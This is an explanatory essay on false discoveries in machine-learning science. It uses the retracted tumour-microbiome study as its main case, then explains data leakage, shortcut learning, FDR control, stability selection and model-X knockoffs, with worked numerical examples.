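The feature rankings exposed the problem. Gihawi and colleagues began to look closely because the top features included microbes from the deep sea and other places unlike the human body. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, add that the top feature for bladder cancer was a genus that lives mainly on seaweed, and the top feature for prostate cancer was one from deep-sea hot vents. An importance ranking can thus help find faults in the data even when it is worthless as a list of discoveries. But this works only if an expert can recognise an absurd entry. If the normalisation had happened to tag a common gut bacterium, the ranking would have looked plausible.

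### How a zero could reveal the type of cancer

The most likely explanation is that the cancers were unevenly distributed among the laboratories. Zhu and colleagues point out that ten tumour types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, came only from the sequencing centre at the University of North Carolina. Suppose a normalisation method lowers every value from one centre by 0.2 to make the centres comparable. A sample with no reads then gets a value that shows which centre it came from, and the centre narrows down the type of cancer. The centre alone could not separate adrenocortical carcinoma from the other nine types, but the method also corrected for the hospital that supplied the tumour, and that correction could narrow down the type further. Gihawi and colleagues say they do not know exactly where the procedure went wrong.

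Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, defended the original conclusions. Most of them had worked on the 2020 study. They made four main points:

- Nobody gave the normalisation method the type of cancer.
- Within each of seven sequencing centres, models trained on raw counts were as accurate as models trained on normalised counts, and relied on similar genera.
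- Only about 1% of the genomes in their database contained any human DNA, and removing the 145 affected genera made no material difference to the models.
- The complete human genome was not available in 2020. When they used it to clean the data again, a model could still tell 24 cancers apart, with an average accuracy of about 83%. Always guessing the most common cancer would have been right about 8% of the time.

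The first point is correct, since the method did use the sample type (tumour, blood or normal tissue), but it does not settle the matter. gtonkinhill (2023), in *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses*, showed that sample type was correlated with hospital and sequencing centre. In a simulation of 200 samples with no disease signal, gtonkinhill assigned a fake disease to some samples and told the normalisation method which ones. When the fake disease was spread evenly over the laboratory batches, the method did no visible harm. When the disease was more common in some batches than others, the normalised samples separated into sick and healthy. The simulation shows that normalisation can create a false signal, but, as gtonkinhill acknowledges, it does not show that this explains the cancer results, because the simulated method received the disease label itself. Sepich-Poore and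 colleagues accept that information about cancer type could in theory have entered through the centres and hospitals, but consider the effect too small to matter.

Their comparison within centres is weaker evidence than it looks. All samples from one centre receive the same correction, so comparing those samples cannot reveal a tag that marks the centre. The comparison does show that the raw counts also differ between cancers, but those differences need not come from microbes that belong to the cancer, because tumours sequenced at one centre came from different hospitals and parts of the body. When gtonkinhill used normal tissue to remove such differences from the original counts, the samples no longer grouped by cancer. However, normal tissue is an imperfect control because it may contain the same bacteria as the tumour next to it.

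### The retractions

*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in June 2024, after other papers had cited it 610 times. According to the notice, reviewers had confirmed that some findings were affected and that "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. The senior author, Rob Knight, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the retraction was warranted but the main conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

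More than a dozen later studies had used the same data. One of them, published in 2022, built models to predict cancer patients' survival and response to drugs from the microbes in their tumours. *Retraction Note* (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, 2025) reports that after the *Nature* retraction the researchers repeated their analysis with updated methods, could not reproduce their results and withdrew the paper. Another study had linked microbes to survival in adrenocortical carcinoma, the cancer with the shrimp virus. Its journal issued an *Expression of Concern* (2024) while the researchers re-analysed their data. Because both papers had started from the same faulty table, they were not independent support for the 2020 findings, though they may have looked like it.

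### Data leakage

Computer scientists call this kind of error data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan define it in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) as a spurious relationship between the features and the outcome, caused by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Leakage usually makes a model look more accurate than it would be in practice. They distinguish three broad types.

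**The training and test data are not properly separated.** Suppose a team measures 10,000 genes in 100 patients, and none of the genes is related to the disease being studied. The team picks the twenty genes most strongly correlated with the disease across all 100 patients, and only then sets aside 30 patients for testing. Because the team used the test patients' data to choose the genes, the genes will seem to predict the disease in those patients too. Other examples are using the test data to fill in missing values and having the same record in both sets.

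**The model uses a feature it should not have.** Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from features that included the use of drugs to treat it. Such a model can be very accurate and still be no help in predicting who will develop the condition. Spotting this kind of leakage takes knowledge of the subject, because the feature's illegitimacy can't be seen in the numbers.

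**The test data do not represent the population that the claim is about.** A study of tissue images, for example, claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but used images of the same patients for both training and testing. Another study, on diagnosing autism, left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest.

Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields when it was last updated in May 2024. The reviews behind it differ widely: one in clinical epidemiology found problems in 48 of 71 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. Neither total estimates how common leakage is, because the list covers only fields where someone has looked for it. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower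 bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. They also note that a paper with leakage may still have reached a true conclusion, though its evidence is weaker than it seemed.

The error in the microbiome study partly fits the first type, because the team normalised all the samples together before splitting them. But splitting them first might not have helped. If the team had calculated the corrections for each centre and hospital from the training samples alone and then applied them to the test samples, the test samples would have received the same tags.

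### A shortcut in chest X-rays

Medical images have the same problem. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a finding by Zech and colleagues that models trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from one hospital did not work well on X-rays from another. The hospitals produced their images in slightly different ways. When a model relies on such differences instead of signs of disease, researchers call this shortcut learning.

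Testing on held-out data can fail to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 X-rays, and 40% of the patients at the first hospital have pneumonia but only 5% at the second. A model that recognises only the hospital will give all images from the first hospital the same score, and all images from the second a lower one. It will rank a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. Tests on held-out images from the same two hospitals will give about the same figure, however many images are used. Within either hospital the figure is 50%, which is no better than guessing. A real model would combine such a shortcut with some true signs of disease, so it would lose only some of its accuracy at a new hospital, and researchers could easily blame the loss on a different mix of patients.

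### Why error control would have passed the virus

If someone had tested every genus in the normalised table for an association with adrenocortical carcinoma and controlled the FDR at 5%, Hepandensovirus would have passed easily. The 148 samples at or below the critical value included 71 of the 79 adrenocortical tumours. If the values had been unrelated to cancer type, we would expect fewer than one. The probability of this happening by chance is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, even after multiplying by 17,625 to allow for having picked the most favourable cut-off from the data. A Bonferroni correction for 1,993 genera, which is stricter than FDR control, requires a p-value of only about 0.000025.

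The test would have been correct to reject the null hypothesis that the column was unrelated to the type of cancer, because the virus really was associated with the cancer in the processed data. But the table contained no evidence against the null hypothesis that mattered, which was that the virus is unrelated to the type of cancer in patients. FDR control relies on each number in the table being a measurement of what its column heading describes, and does not test whether it is.

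A larger study with the same normalisation would have given the virus an even smaller p-value. By contrast, the chance correlations of the noise genes discussed earlier shrink as the number of patients grows.

### Checks that can catch an artefact

The simplest check is to look at the raw values of the top features. None of the 79 adrenocortical tumours had any Hepandensovirus reads in the raw counts, so there was no association to find.

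Austin and Korem correctly argue in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* that this kind of check can mislead, because a legitimate transformation can also turn a feature that is almost all zeros into one associated with a disease. For instance, if researchers add a small constant to each count and divide by the total number of microbial reads, a zero becomes a lower value in samples with more reads, and some cancers may really contain more microbes than others. A model could use that difference to make sound predictions, but a paper that reported it as a finding about one virus would still be wrong, because the difference is in the total number of microbes.

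A second check is a negative control, an analysis of data in which the claimed effect cannot be present. The control must keep the suspected artefact while removing the biology. The table of zeros did this. Sepich-Poore and colleagues instead shuffled the cancer labels or the counts, and the accuracy of their models fell, as it should. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any artefact, so accuracy would have fallen whether or not the original signal was real. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use a comparable control, running their methods on networks with random weights.

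Laboratories can also run physical controls. Dohlman, Mjelle and colleagues (2026), in *Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome*, mixed human and microbial DNA in known proportions and sequenced the mixtures, along with blank samples with no added DNA. Skin bacteria appeared in nearly all the mixtures and in the blanks, so they must have come from the handling. In a simulated sample of purely human DNA, filtering with an older reference genome left about 5 million human reads that could be mistaken for microbial ones, while their new method left none.

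The most demanding check is to repeat the study on new samples with a different method. Dohlman and colleagues did this with 16,369 tumour genomes from the United Kingdom. They removed species that appeared at similar rates in every type of cancer, as probable contaminants. After that, only cancers of the bowel, throat, oesophagus and stomach, where microbes normally live, consistently showed more microbes than the background level. The filter would also remove any microbe that lives in all tumours equally, but such a microbe could not tell one cancer from another, so it would not support the claim that almost every cancer has a separate signature.

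A new analysis of the Cancer Genome Atlas supports the same conclusion. ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome* reports that the Johns Hopkins group behind the 2023 critique examined 5,734 samples and still found microbes doctors have long linked to cancer, such as human papillomavirus and the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. The retracted study had typically counted 56 times as many microbial reads.

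*Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. It compared two cleaned-up microbial profiles of the Atlas, one from each side of the dispute, across 24 cancers. For about 20, the cancer's profile in one version was more similar to its profile in the other version than to the profiles of other cancers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the signatures are biological and do not come from the processing. The agreement makes it unlikely that one team's software created them. But most of the samples were the same in both versions, so any bacteria introduced by a particular hospital or laboratory would appear in both.

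Ma and colleagues also compared the profiles with clinical tests on the same patients. Both profiles were good at detecting human papillomavirus and poor at detecting *Helicobacter pylori* and hepatitis B. They then used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to look for links between microbes and the types of cell in each tumour. They shuffled the sample labels to see how many links chance could produce, which was the right control here because chance was the suspected error. In most cancers, no more links passed the procedure than chance could produce.

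*Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance* (2026) compared estimates from the Atlas with a different kind of measurement: bacterial abundances in mouth tumours that an earlier study had obtained by sequencing a gene that all bacteria carry. Estimates from PathSeq, the software that Dohlman and colleagues later extended, had a correlation of 0.73 with the earlier measurements. Estimates from the retracted study's method had a correlation of −0.03.

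## Why not leave the checking to later experiments?

Correcting for many tests removes some real findings along with the false ones, and it doesn't remove artefacts, as the shrimp virus in the cancer data showed. A research team might skip the correction, pass on the whole list and let later experiments separate the true findings from the false ones. This can work when experiments are cheap, but when they are expensive, the team may use most of them to test false findings.

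The case for error control has four premises:

- Every method gives an answer, even on noise. Allen and colleagues point out that feature selection always returns some features, and that a clustering algorithm told to find five groups always returns five.
- People treat the answer as a finding. According to Allen and colleagues, most users of these methods do not validate their interpretations at all.
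- Follow-up experiments are expensive and cover only a few candidates.
- Accuracy on held-out data is evidence about the model as a whole, not about each feature in it.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, showed that a model chosen for its accuracy can include variables unrelated to the outcome. Their data recorded the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that makes vitamin B2. They left six genes intact and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across the samples, so none of the shuffled genes could have a real link to vitamin production. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. They chose the size of the penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data and finds the setting that best predicts the held-out parts. The model included 14 of the shuffled genes.

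### What ten experiments can find

In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease-leading biomarker interactions*, Yang Lu says biologists can usually afford to test only "say, 10" interactions between genes, not 100 or 1,000. Lu is a biomedical engineer who develops methods for finding such interactions.

Suppose a team tests 1,000 candidate genes, 20 of which affect a disease. Each test has a power of 0.8, and the team reports every gene with a p-value below 0.05. On average, it will report 16 of the 20 genes that affect the disease (20 × 0.8) and 49 of the 980 that don't (980 × 0.05). Only about a quarter of these 65 findings are real, so if the team ran follow-up experiments on ten genes drawn at random from the list, it would test about 2.5 real effects on average. If the ten genes came from a list with an FDR of 10%, it would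 test about nine.

The price is a shorter list. The table gives approximate averages for the same 1,000 genes, assuming independent tests and equally strong real effects.

| Rule | Genes listed | Real | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value below 0.05 | 65 | 16 | 49 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, FDR 20% | 9.5 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, FDR 10% | 5.8 | 5.2 | 0.6 |

A laboratory that can run ten experiments would do better here with the 20% limit, because the 10% limit would leave about four of those experiments unused and miss two or three more real genes than the 20% limit would.

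If the laboratory tested the ten genes with the smallest p-values instead of drawing genes at random, about eight would be real, even without any correction. But importance scores are not p-values, and a biased score can put noise at the top. The laboratory also cannot tell from the ranking alone whether eight of its ten genes are real or none are. If none of the 1,000 genes had any effect, it would spend its whole budget on noise, whereas the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10% would return an empty list in about nine out of ten such studies.

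### Allen's warning

At the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 2019, Genevera Allen, a statistician then at Rice University, warned about unreliable discoveries. The BBC headlined its story "Machine learning 'causing science crisis'". The story, which beSpacific's *AAAS* reproduces, called the results of machine-learning analyses "misleading and often completely wrong".

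Argamon (2019), in *People Cause Replication Problems, Not Machine Learning*, objected that the headlines did not match the talk. By Argamon's account, Allen had discussed several published studies that used clustering to define subtypes of a disease. The subtypes were not reproducible, which the researchers could have found by checking whether their clusters persisted after small changes to the data. Argamon attributed the failures to poor reasoning and missing controls, and pointed out that nobody blames statistics for a crisis when people misuse it.

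Allen was surprised by the reaction and clarified the warning in Rice News' *Q&A with Genevera Allen*. Allen said that the evidence of a problem was anecdotal and that the share of machine-learning discoveries that fail to reproduce was unknown. Allen proposed that journals require a separate validation study or a section on uncertainty for every such discovery, since they already ask for p-values or confidence intervals when researchers test a hypothesis stated in advance.

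Argamon is right that careful researchers can avoid these errors. But the errors are easy to make with a tool that always returns clusters and doesn't show how uncertain those clusters are, which is a good reason to make the check a routine part of the analysis.

### Is exploratory work exempt?

The best-known argument against correction comes from epidemiology. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argued that any correction that prevents false positives also makes researchers miss real effects. He rejected the assumption behind routine correction, that chance is the first explanation for whatever we observe, because empirical research presupposes that nature follows regular laws. He argued that when the data are real observations rather than random numbers, scientists make fewer errors of interpretation without correction, and that they should not be so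 afraid of false leads that they miss important findings. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) calls this the clearest objection to correction and notes that Rothman was the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*.

Rothman is right that correction misses real findings. In the example above, a 10% limit on the FDR cut the number of real genes found from 16 to about five. Whether the limit is worth that loss depends on how many of the candidates are real. If 500 of the 1,000 genes were real, testing at 0.05 without correction would give 400 true findings and 25 false ones, so only about 6% of the list would be wrong. An epidemiologist who studies a few exposures, each with a good reason to suspect it, may be in this position. A team that gives an algorithm ten thousand genes usually cannot expect such a high share to be real, because even if nature follows regular laws, those laws do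 not connect every gene to every disease.

Rothman also wrote five years before Benjamini and Hochberg published their procedure, which adapts to the share of real effects. With 500 real genes, a 10% limit would put the cut-off at about 0.04 and find about 388 of them, compared with 400 without correction. The correction misses many more real effects mainly when most candidates are false, which is also when an uncorrected list is least useful.

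Researchers can reasonably publish an uncorrected list as a set of leads, as long as they also report how many candidates they tested. Readers can then estimate how many findings chance alone would have produced.

### Does good prediction vouch for the features?

Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests, thought accuracy was the better test. He argued in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that the more accurately a model predicts, the more reliable its information about the process behind the data. In one example, he predicted survival from 19 features of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone survives is wrong for 20.6% of the patients. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, was wrong for 17.4% and a random forest for 12.3%.

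The two models also ranked different features as most important. The regression ranked features 7 and 11 highest, but a regression with only those two was wrong 22.9% of the time, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives. The forest ranked features 12 and 17 highest, and a forest with either one alone was wrong only 14.3% of the time. That error rate is probably a little too low, because Breiman seems to have chosen the features using all the patients and then tested them on subsets of the same patients. Still, the example supports Breiman's point that a ranking from a model that barely predicts deserves little trust.

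A ranking from an accurate model doesn't necessarily deserve much trust. Breiman's own paper named the Rashomon effect, in which equally good models rely on different features. With 30 features, there are about 140,000 possible five-feature regressions, and usually many of them predict almost as well as the best one. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, the new decision tree could look quite different from the old one and have almost the same error. We can therefore use accuracy to rule out bad models but not to choose between good ones. Gan and colleagues also found no link between accuracy and stability in their tests, which counts against Breiman's view.

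### Expert judgement and replication

Experts can catch errors that no statistical test will, such as a report of seaweed bacteria in a bladder tumour. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend that a person evaluate the findings after the statistical checks. But experts are worse at rejecting false findings that sound plausible. Breiman showed a group of Colorado judges a decision tree for delays in criminal cases, in which one split singled out a district with longer delays. He deliberately did not comment on it, but on the way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The split may well have been correct, but the judge accepted it because it matched an existing belief, and would probably have accepted a chance result just as readily. Experts who reject everything that surprises them will also reject real discoveries, and researchers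 often search thousands of genes in order to find something unexpected.

Replication in new data is a better check than any correction, and it can expose an artefact specific to the first laboratory. Suppose the team with 65 findings could retest them all in a new sample of the same size. About 13 real genes and two or three false ones would pass at 0.05, even with no correction to the first list. This works well when one new dataset measures every candidate at once. It is much less practical when each candidate needs its own experiment, and that is when the share of false findings in the first list matters most.

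Allen and colleagues warn that a replicated result can still be wrong if the follow-up study makes the same mistake. Argamon describes a case from the University of Iowa, where Beth Wellman and colleagues reported in the 1930s that preschool raised children's IQ, though less for children who started with high scores. These studies and others that followed had a lasting influence on government policy. By 1940 critics had shown that regression to the mean and other statistical artefacts could explain the Iowa results. A child who scores unusually low on one test tends to score closer to the average on the next, with or without preschool, so another study of the same design would have found the same pattern.

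### Splitting the data once

A team that cannot collect new data can imitate replication by splitting the data it has. It uses one part to fit models, rank features and choose hypotheses, then tests them on the other part. The p-values from the second part are valid because its patients had no influence on the choice. The team also has far fewer tests to correct for. If it picks 20 genes out of 10,000, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.0025, compared with 0.000005 for testing all the genes.

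Splitting the patients into two parts leaves a smaller sample for each stage. A test with 80% power on all the patients has only about 51% power on half of them, at the same cut-off of 0.05. The choice of hypotheses also depends on how the patients were split, so another random split may give a different list. Allen and colleagues add that some researchers consider discovery too difficult with only part of the data.

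Allen and colleagues also describe a version that needs no p-values. The team builds a new model from only the selected features and measures its error on the held-out part of the data. This tests the selected features as a whole, and it is often unclear how small the error must be to validate them. With either version, a random split will leave the same artefacts in both parts.

### Splitting the data many times

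Stability selection, the method that Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed, replaces the single split with many:

1. Draw a random half of the samples.
2. Run a selection algorithm, such as the lasso, until it has chosen q features.
3. Repeat this about 100 times with new random halves.
4. Keep the features that the algorithm chose in at least a share π of the runs.

If there are p features in total, the expected number of false selections is at most

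q² / ((2π − 1) p).

With q = 30, p = 1,000 and π = 0.9, the limit is 900 / (0.8 × 1,000), or about 1.1. Lowering π to 0.6 raises the limit to 4.5, and lowering q to 15 with π at 0.9 reduces it to about 0.3.

The proof starts by dividing the samples into two halves. An algorithm that treats all noise features alike, and does no worse than guessing, will choose a given noise feature from one half with a probability of at most q/p, here 3%. The two halves contain different samples, so the probability of choosing it from both is at most 3% × 3%, or 0.09%. A feature that the algorithm chooses in 90% of all possible halves can be missing from the first half in 10% of the divisions and from the second half in another 10%, so the algorithm must choose it from both halves in at least 80% of them. The algorithm chooses a given noise feature from both halves in at most 0.09% of divisions on average,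 so the probability that it does so in at least 80% of them is at most 0.09 / 80, or about 0.11%. Over 1,000 features, the expected number of noise features chosen this often is therefore at most about 1.1.

The bound limits the number of false findings, not their share. One false finding matters little in a list of twenty but makes up half of a list of two.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried the method on the vitamin data with the 4,082 shuffled genes. The first four genes it selected were all intact. A variant that also changes the penalty on each gene at random ranked all six intact genes above every shuffled one. In another test, they shuffled 160 genes independently, so that no two had a real link, and searched for links among the 12,720 possible pairs. They set the method to allow at most 30 false links on average, and it found very few or none, while the ordinary method, without the repeated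 halving, found many more.

But the vitamin test was easier than most real problems. Because Meinshausen and Bühlmann shuffled the 4,082 genes together, those genes kept their correlations with one another but lost any correlation with the six intact genes. In real data, a noise gene that correlates with an important gene is more likely to enter the model than other noise genes. This violates the assumption that the algorithm treats all noise features alike, called exchangeability. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that this assumption is not guaranteed to hold for real data, but they report that the bound held up well in their examples.

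Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the need for exchangeability and for an algorithm that does better than random guessing by changing what the bound counts. Their bound limits the number of selected features that the underlying algorithm would rarely choose, whether or not those features are real. If the lasso regularly picks a noise gene because it correlates with a real one, that gene does not count as an error under their definition.

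Correlation can also hide real findings. Diaconis and Efron resampled the hepatitis data 500 times, and none of the four features from an earlier analysis appeared in more than 60% of the samples. They concluded that nobody should take those features too seriously. Breiman later attributed the result for feature 12, one of the four, to its strong correlation with feature 17. A model that includes one gains little from adding the other, so the selections are split between them. One or the other appeared in seven of the ten samples that Diaconis and Efron listed, but neither would pass a threshold of 0.9 alone. A team can avoid missing such findings by counting how often the algorithm chooses at least one member of a correlated group and reporting the group as the finding.

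Stability selection does not protect against artefacts, because an artefact in the data can be selected as consistently as a real effect. In the cancer microbiome data, a random half of the samples would contain about 35 of the adrenocortical tumours that shared one value for the shrimp virus, so a decision tree could easily select the virus in almost every run.

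## How do knockoffs limit the share of false features?

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the outcome. A research team makes one for every feature, trains a model on the features and knockoffs together, and selects the features that are clearly more important to the model than their knockoffs. Counting the knockoffs that outrank their originals gives a rough estimate of how many irrelevant features were selected, so the team can choose a cut-off that keeps the FDR below a set level.

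A false discovery here is a selected feature that adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known. Knockoffs work with almost any model and need no p-values, but researchers must know how the features vary together, and the method can fail when that knowledge is poor.

### Why every conditional test needs an assumption

A marginal association is easy to test by shuffling the outcomes among the patients many times and counting how often the association is at least as strong as in the real data. This gives a valid p-value whatever the distribution of the data.

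A conditional test has to compare patients who are alike in all the other features. If the only other feature is sex, the team can test men and women separately and combine the results. But if the other features are continuous, such as gene activities, no two patients match exactly.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that this problem has no general solution. If a test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the null hypothesis is true, it also detects any real conditional association at most 5% of the time, regardless of the number of patients. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

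For intuition, suppose gene X gives information about a disease that a blood measurement Z does not. Now imagine a second world in which the distant decimal places of Z encode X. In that world, X adds nothing once Z is known exactly, so the null hypothesis is true. But nobody who lacks the code can use a sample of patients to tell the two worlds apart, so a test that has to be valid in the second world cannot reject the null hypothesis in the first.

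Every useful conditional test therefore has to rule out some distributions in advance. Traditional tests do this by assuming a formula for how the outcome depends on the features, such as logistic regression. Even when the formula is right, the p-values can be wrong if there are many features. Candès and colleagues simulated 500 patients with 200 features, none of which affected the outcome. Logistic regression should give an irrelevant feature a p-value of 0.05 or less in 5% of such datasets, but it did so in 17%. In a larger simulation, applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to logistic regression p-values with a target FDR of 10% resulted in an FDR above 50%.

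Shah and Peters note that the problem becomes testable if we know how a feature is distributed given the other features. Candès and colleagues use this exception in their method, model-X knockoffs. They assume that the joint distribution of the features is known, but nothing about how the outcome depends on them.

This trade makes sense when researchers know more about the features than about the disease. Geneticists, for example, have the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people and good models of how neighbouring variants are correlated, but they often know little about how those variants cause a disease. Data that don't record outcomes also help, because they show how the features vary together.

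### What a copy has to get right

Suppose gene A affects a disease and gene B does not, but the two have a correlation of 0.6, so B is also associated with the disease. If the team made a copy of B by shuffling its values among the patients, the copy would lose its correlation with A and therefore with the disease. B would usually score higher than its copy, and the team would report B as a discovery. Barber and Candès, who introduced knockoffs for linear models in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), warn that shuffled copies can control the FDR extremely poorly.

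A valid knockoff of B has the same correlation with A as B does, so it has the same misleading association with the disease. More generally, knockoffs must have the swap property, which means that exchanging any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The team must also make the knockoffs without looking at the outcome.

The swap property leaves open how strongly a feature correlates with its own knockoff. The weaker that correlation, the more easily a real feature can score higher than its knockoff. An exact copy would satisfy the swap property but always tie with the original, so the team would discover nothing.

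### From importance scores to a list

The procedure has five steps:

1. Make a knockoff of each feature.
2. Train a model on the features and knockoffs together, which doubles the number of inputs.
3. Compute an importance score for every input.
4. Subtract each knockoff's score from the score of its original. The difference is called W.
5. Report every feature whose W is at or above a threshold t.

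The training and scoring must treat features and knockoffs alike, so that swapping a feature with its knockoff would only swap their scores. The team can otherwise choose its method freely, for instance by fitting both a lasso and a random forest and using whichever predicts better in cross-validation. A biased score doesn't raise the FDR if the bias helps a feature and its knockoff equally. Gini importance, for example, favours features with many categories, but a knockoff has as many categories as its original. A poor choice of model lowers the power but doesn't raise the FDR.

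A model trained on the real features alone does not meet this condition. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) points out that replacing a feature with its knockoff in such a model, and measuring how much accuracy falls, breaks the required symmetry. The model was trained on the real feature but not on its knockoff. A team therefore has to train a new model to use this filter and cannot use it to check the ranking from a finished one.

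If a feature is null, its knockoff has the same relationship with the outcome and with all the other features, so no one could tell the two columns apart without labels. Swapping the columns turns a W of 2 into a W of −2, so the two values are equally likely. The signs of W for null features therefore behave like independent flips of a fair coin.

Features that matter tend to have large positive values of W. For every null feature with a W of −t or less, we should expect about one null feature with a W of t or more. The number of features at or below −t thus estimates the number of false discoveries at or above t. The filter uses the smallest t for which

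(1 + number of features with W at or below −t) / (number of features with W at or above t) ≤ q,

where q is the FDR the team will accept. Suppose there are twelve features, with W = 9, 8, 7, 6.5, 6, 5, 4, −3, 2.5, 2, −1 and 0.5, and q is 0.2:

| t | Features at or below −t | Features at or above t | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
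| 2 | 1 | 9 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 8 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 1/7 = 0.14 |

The first value of t that meets the limit is 4, so the team reports seven features. Candès and colleagues proved that this rule keeps the FDR at or below q for any number of patients and features and any relationship between the features and the outcome.

The added 1 protects against W values that are positive by chance. Suppose every feature is null. Without the 1, the filter would report something whenever the W furthest from zero was positive, which would happen half the time. Everything reported would be false, so the FDR would be at least 50%.

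But the 1 in the numerator also makes short lists impossible. The numerator is never less than 1, so at q = 0.1 the denominator must be at least 10, and the filter returns either at least ten features or none. In the example it returns none, because ten features qualify only at t = 0.5, where the estimate is 0.30.

A team that expects only a few discoveries can leave out the 1, which would select seven features in the example at q = 0.1. The guarantee is then weaker, because it limits the average of V/(R + 1/q), where V is the number of false discoveries and R is the length of the list. At q = 0.1, two false discoveries in a list of ten count as 2/(10 + 10), or 10%, although the true share is 20%.

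### Knockoffs for neural networks

In *DeepPINK*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018) designed a neural network for this procedure. Each feature and its knockoff first enter a small unit, where they compete for a single connection to the rest of the network. The score depends on the weight each gets in that unit and on how strongly the rest of the network uses the connection. Lu and colleagues wanted to make neural networks more interpretable and reproducible, because existing explanation methods were sensitive to noise. Researchers have since extended knockoffs to interactions between features, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) extended them to signals inside neural networks.

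### How researchers make knockoffs

If the features are independent of one another, researchers can easily make knockoffs by drawing new values for each feature from its own distribution. For correlated features, a general method is to make the knockoffs one at a time, drawing each from the distribution of its original given all the other features and the knockoffs made so far. Candès and colleagues proved that this works, but the calculations are often too complicated to carry out, so researchers use methods suited to particular kinds of data.

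If the features follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution, the team needs only their means, variances and correlations to build knockoffs. A standard regression formula then gives the distribution from which to draw them. Teams often use this method for data that are only roughly normal, in which case the knockoffs match the correlations but may miss other patterns.

Geneticists describe a chromosome with a hidden Markov model, which treats it as a patchwork of a few common ancestral patterns and switches between them at random points. Fast algorithms can make exact knockoffs for data that follow such a model.

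*Deep Knockoffs* (2018) trains a neural network to generate knockoff copies of the features, so researchers don't have to choose a formula for the data's distribution. Training the network takes a lot of data, especially when there are many features.

Medical studies often include a far larger share of sick people than the general population does, which changes the distribution of the features. *On the Construction of Knockoffs in Case-Control Studies* (2018) shows that knockoffs remain valid even if researchers learn the feature distribution from healthy people alone. The guarantee depends only on the null features, and a null feature has the same distribution given the other features in sick and healthy people.

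### The same idea with p-values

The conditional randomisation test, also from Candès and colleagues, gives a p-value for each feature. Analysts repeatedly redraw one feature from its distribution given all the others, leave the other features and the outcome unchanged, and recompute its importance score. If 4 of 999 redrawn versions score at least as high as the real feature, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (1 + 999), or 0.005.

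This test is easier to set up than knockoffs because each redrawn feature has to fit in with the real features but does not have to satisfy the swap property jointly with copies of all the others. The test also had somewhat more power in a simulation with 600 features and 400 observations. But it needs a new score for every redraw of every feature, so it took about three years of computing time in that simulation, compared with about six hours for knockoffs. The team also still needs a method such as Benjamini–Hochberg to turn the p-values into a list, and that method's guarantee does not cover every kind of dependence between tests.

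### Genetic variants for height

Knockoffs suit genetics because neighbouring variants are strongly correlated and researchers have good models of those correlations. In *Multi-resolution localization of causal variants across the genome* (2020), Sesia, Katsevich and colleagues analysed 591,513 single-letter DNA variants in 350,119 unrelated British people from the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Their method, KnockoffZoom, divides the genome into blocks and tests whether each block adds information about a trait beyond what all the other blocks provide. It does this at seven levels, from blocks about 226,000 letters wide down to single variants, and limits the FDR to 10% at each level.

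For height, KnockoffZoom reported 3,284 of the widest blocks and 173 single variants. A standard method that tests marginal associations reported 1,685 findings in the same data, or 795 after merging overlapping ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because the standard method controls the stricter family-wise error rate.

Sesia and colleagues also repeated the analysis with only 30,000 people and checked the findings against a standard analysis of 459,000:

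| Method, applied to height in 30,000 people | Findings | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| KnockoffZoom, FDR 10% | 121 | 8 (6.6%) |
| Standard tests with a very strict cut-off | 54 | 0 |
| Standard tests with Benjamini–Hochberg, FDR 10% | 714 | 203 (28.4%) |

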